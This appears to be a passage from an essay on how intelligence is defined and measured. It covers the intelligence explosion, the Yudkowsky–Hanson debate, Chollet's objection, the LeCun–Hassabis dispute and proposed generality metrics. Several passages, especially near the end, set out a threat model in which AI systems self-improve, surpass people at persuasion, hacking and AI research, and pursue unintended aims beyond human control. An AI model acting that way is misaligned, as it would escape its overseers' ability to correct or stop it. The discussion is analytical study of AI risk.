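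Yudkowsky sets out three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", the returns on effort are logarithmic. If the improvement is the base-2 logarithm of the work invested, 1,024 units of work yield an improvement of 10 units. Adding those 10 units to the work raises the improvement to 10.01402, and reinvesting that raises it to 10.01404, so progress almost stops. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up economic growth, with each system contributing only a tiny part. In an "intelligence explosion", one system improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

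Yudkowsky leans towards expecting an intelligence explosion. He argues that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Later advances such as agriculture and science came from people who could not enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to increase its own size and speed. He calls his summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified" and treats the size of the returns as an open problem.

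These arguments require a unit for measuring improvements in intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers called the key claim the "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in some systems' intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Suppose successive machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800 on a test. The gains double each time, but on a logarithmic scale they are all the same size. If the scores only rank the machines, there is no way to tell whether progress is accelerating.

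Chess is a real case in which the returns to computing power appear different depending on how performance is measured. Yudkowsky notes that raising a program's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, by equal steps takes exponentially more computing power. Measured by rating, the returns appear to diminish steeply. But a player rated 400 points above another should score about ten points for every one the opponent gets, and a lead of 800 points raises the ratio to about a hundred to one. Steady growth in rating is therefore exponential growth in the ratio of expected scores.

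Formal measures of intelligence would make an intelligence explosion look like slowing progress. Universal intelligence scores cannot exceed 1, so the scores of successive machines must eventually rise by smaller amounts, perhaps from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.875, whatever the machines can do in the world. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a definition by Matt Mahoney, who required self-improvement to increase the Kolmogorov complexity of an isolated program, which provably grows only as the logarithm of time. This would limit real machines only if they needed that kind of growth to invent powerful technologies, a premise Yudkowsky calls "blatantly false". He also doubts that his own definition, optimization power, suits the subject, because the smallness of the target an optimizer hits doesn't correspond directly to most of what historians can observe.

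Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion with Robin Hanson in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson reasoned from earlier accelerations in growth, such as those that followed the arrival of farming and industry. He expected innovations to spread through the economy, so no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that human brains had stayed much the same throughout, so this history was a poor guide to a mind that could redesign itself.

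In 2013 Yudkowsky attributed the combustion outcome to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed this as a fair account. Hanson still expects large changes. He has predicted that the world economy could come to double somewhere between once a month and once a year. Doubling every month would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year. The two could adopt the same definition of intelligence and still disagree, because their dispute is about how large the returns are and how quickly others can copy them.

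François Chollet's objection is more fundamental, since he doubts that a mind has much intelligence apart from its situation. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that a brain works only with a suitable body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, would probably not do well. Improving the brain alone would therefore achieve little, because its surroundings would limit it. Chollet added that science already improves itself, since its discoveries help scientists make more, yet exponentially growing effort has produced only roughly linear progress.

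In a reply published through MIRI later that year, Yudkowsky argued that a mind only has to suit the actual universe, which is orderly, and that people have done many things evolution did not prepare them for, such as travelling to the moon. His point about unchanging brains also applies to science, since scientists can't upgrade theirs.

The moon landing supports both Chollet's objection and the opposing view. It shows that a species can succeed in conditions very different from those that shaped it. But it took hundreds of thousands of people and centuries of accumulated knowledge, so it is weak evidence about what one improved brain could do alone. Chollet's objection is stronger against an isolated machine than against one that can read what people have written, hire people and run many copies of itself.

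### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025 the dispute moved to whether humans have general intelligence. LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that the concept "makes absolutely no sense", The Decoder reported. He said people use it to mean human-level intelligence, but he considers human intelligence highly specialized. In his view, humans seem general to themselves because they can't imagine problems beyond them. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they can't remember enough positions to search far ahead.

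Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. He called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he considered brains and today's large AI models approximately general. He granted that people play chess imperfectly, but found it more remarkable that people evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

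Goldfeder and colleagues responded two months later that humans have neither general intelligence in Hassabis's sense nor universal intelligence in Legg and Hutter's. They argued that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their time, memory and attention are finite.

The claim about the fraction is correct. There are about $10^{18}$ strings of 60 bits, so writing down an arbitrary rule that answers yes or no to each of them takes about $10^{18}$ bits. A brain that could store $10^{15}$ bits could store almost none of these rules. But a computer with a billion times as much memory would have the same problem with strings of 100 bits. The argument applies to every physical machine, so it doesn't show that people are more specialized than an AI would be, or that an AI couldn't be far more general than people.

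Goldfeder and colleagues also reject Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible". They cite the No Free Lunch theorem and argue that a system with finite energy must spread it over infinitely many tasks, leaving almost none for each. But Legg and Hutter's measure gives tasks unequal weights, and the energy argument would be a good objection only if the weights were equal. If the weights were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a system that mastered the first ten tasks and ignored the rest would get more than 99.9 percent of the maximum score. Under Legg and Hutter's actual weights, a system might have to master a great many environments to score that well. Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger point when they demand that a definition be usable for measuring progress, since Legg and Hutter admitted that practical challenges remained.

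They propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills, which resembles Chollet's approach, but they reject humans as the benchmark and avoid the word "general". They expect the best systems to be specialists, and conclude that protein folding and laundry folding should be done by different AIs.

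Comparing systems by how fast they learn again requires choosing how to weight the tasks. Suppose one system learns to translate in 2 hours and to design circuits in 20, while another takes 10 hours to learn translation and 5 to learn circuit design. If the tasks count equally, the second is faster, with an average of 7.5 hours against 11. If translation counts nine times as much as circuit design, the first is faster, with 3.8 hours against 9.5. Goldfeder and colleagues leave the definition of usefulness to others, so they don't supply the weights.

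Much of the argument about risk still applies if intelligence is defined as SAI. A system that could adapt to beat humans at any task could learn to beat them at persuasion, breaking into computers and designing AI. Specialization makes little difference to this if one system can contain many specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for this and note that some existing models already send different queries to different parts of themselves. A sceptic could still hope that separate specialists would be easier to control than a single agent with one goal, but that is an argument about how people will build and connect the systems.

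### Which disputes are about words

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace many such disagreements to two conceptions of intelligence. *Realists* regard it as a single universal capacity that systems have to different degrees, while *pluralists* regard it as many capacities, each tied to its context, which can't be measured on a common scale. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by keeping track of distance and direction, a method that would fail in a forest. A realist thinks that ants and humans solve the same navigation problem in different ways, whereas a pluralist thinks that they solve different problems, so it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent.

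These conceptions of intelligence affect which AI risks people worry about. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists tend to worry most about superintelligence and to favour rules based on a system's general capabilities. Pluralists worry about different dangers in each area, such as biased decisions in criminal justice or the loss of jobs, and prefer rules for each use. When larger language models do better at many tasks, realists may see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists may see improvement on particular benchmarks. Oldenburg and colleagues call a disagreement empirical if more data could settle it and paradigmatic if it depends on conceptions of intelligence like these.

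By this test, LeCun and Hassabis disagree mostly about words when they argue over whether humans are general. Both accept that computers beat the best human players and that finite systems must specialize. LeCun said in a talk, reported by Columbia Engineering, that he hated the term "artificial general intelligence" but believed machines could reach human-level intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that he and Hassabis separately said at Davos in January 2026 that the large language models of the time were not a path to it.

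They also disagree about facts. Hassabis thinks artificial general intelligence is possible within five years, as The Decoder reported later in 2026, whereas LeCun has called people who expect it in a year or two "completely delusional". Researchers can test whether a system trained on everything can match a specialist at protein folding. Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement about the size of the returns is also factual. Müller and Cannon's objection starts with the meaning of a word, but once both sides agree on that meaning, they still have to find out whether very capable systems would revise their goals.

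The line between the two conceptions is not entirely clear. Oldenburg and colleagues describe Legg and Hutter's formula as realist because it adds up results from different environments, which assumes that the results can be compared. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025), published by the same three researchers in the same month, reserves "realism" for the belief in a hidden property that explains a system's success. It cites Legg and Hutter as an example of the other approach, which measures how widely a system succeeds. The second description fits the formula better, because one can add up a system's results without believing that a single property produced them all.

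### Making the argument without a formula

Yudkowsky doesn't think the risk argument needs a definition of intelligence. He compares defining intelligence to defining fire when someone asks why fire is hot. Defining fire with a theory of combustion would already begin to answer that question, and he thinks it is wiser to point at the bright, hot stuff coming out of the burning sticks. For intelligence, he points at what comes out of brains and lets people play chess, price bonds, invent guns and discover gravity. If a machine had enough of it to transform the solar system, he argues, it wouldn't matter whether anyone called the machine intelligent, because "choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality."

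One can therefore restate the argument in terms of tasks. AI systems may come to outperform people at tasks that bring power, such as persuasion, engineering, breaking into computers and AI research, and they may pursue aims that people did not intend. If both happen, people may be unable to stop them. Testing how well a system writes code or finds security flaws does not require a reference machine or a baseline distribution.

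Dhar and colleagues offer a simple formula for breadth of this kind. If $f_M(t)$ is how well a model $M$ does at task $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $Q$ gives the probability of each task, the model's generality is its expected performance:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbf{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)].$$

This has the same form as Legg and Hutter's sum, but it covers a list of tasks chosen by the evaluator rather than all computable environments. It does not assume a hidden capacity, but the evaluator still has to choose the weights in $Q$.

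An average can also leave out information that matters for safety. Suppose ten tasks count equally, from simple arithmetic to taking over a power grid. A model that completes only the five easiest scores 0.5, and so does a model that completes only the five hardest. Dhar and colleagues recognize this problem and add a second formula, under which a model is more general the less its successes are spread out over levels of difficulty. But if one model succeeds at every difficulty from 0 to 5 and another at every difficulty from 5 to 10, their successes are equally spread out, so they get the same score on this formula too. A model that succeeds only from 0 to 1 counts as more general than either. A list of what each model can do is more useful for judging danger than either score.

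The task-based version of the argument avoids the dispute over whether human intelligence is general, and a pluralist could accept it without ranking any minds. It still needs the claim about the system's aims, because a model may pass every test of coding and persuasion only because people asked it to, and its results don't show what it would do if nobody had asked.
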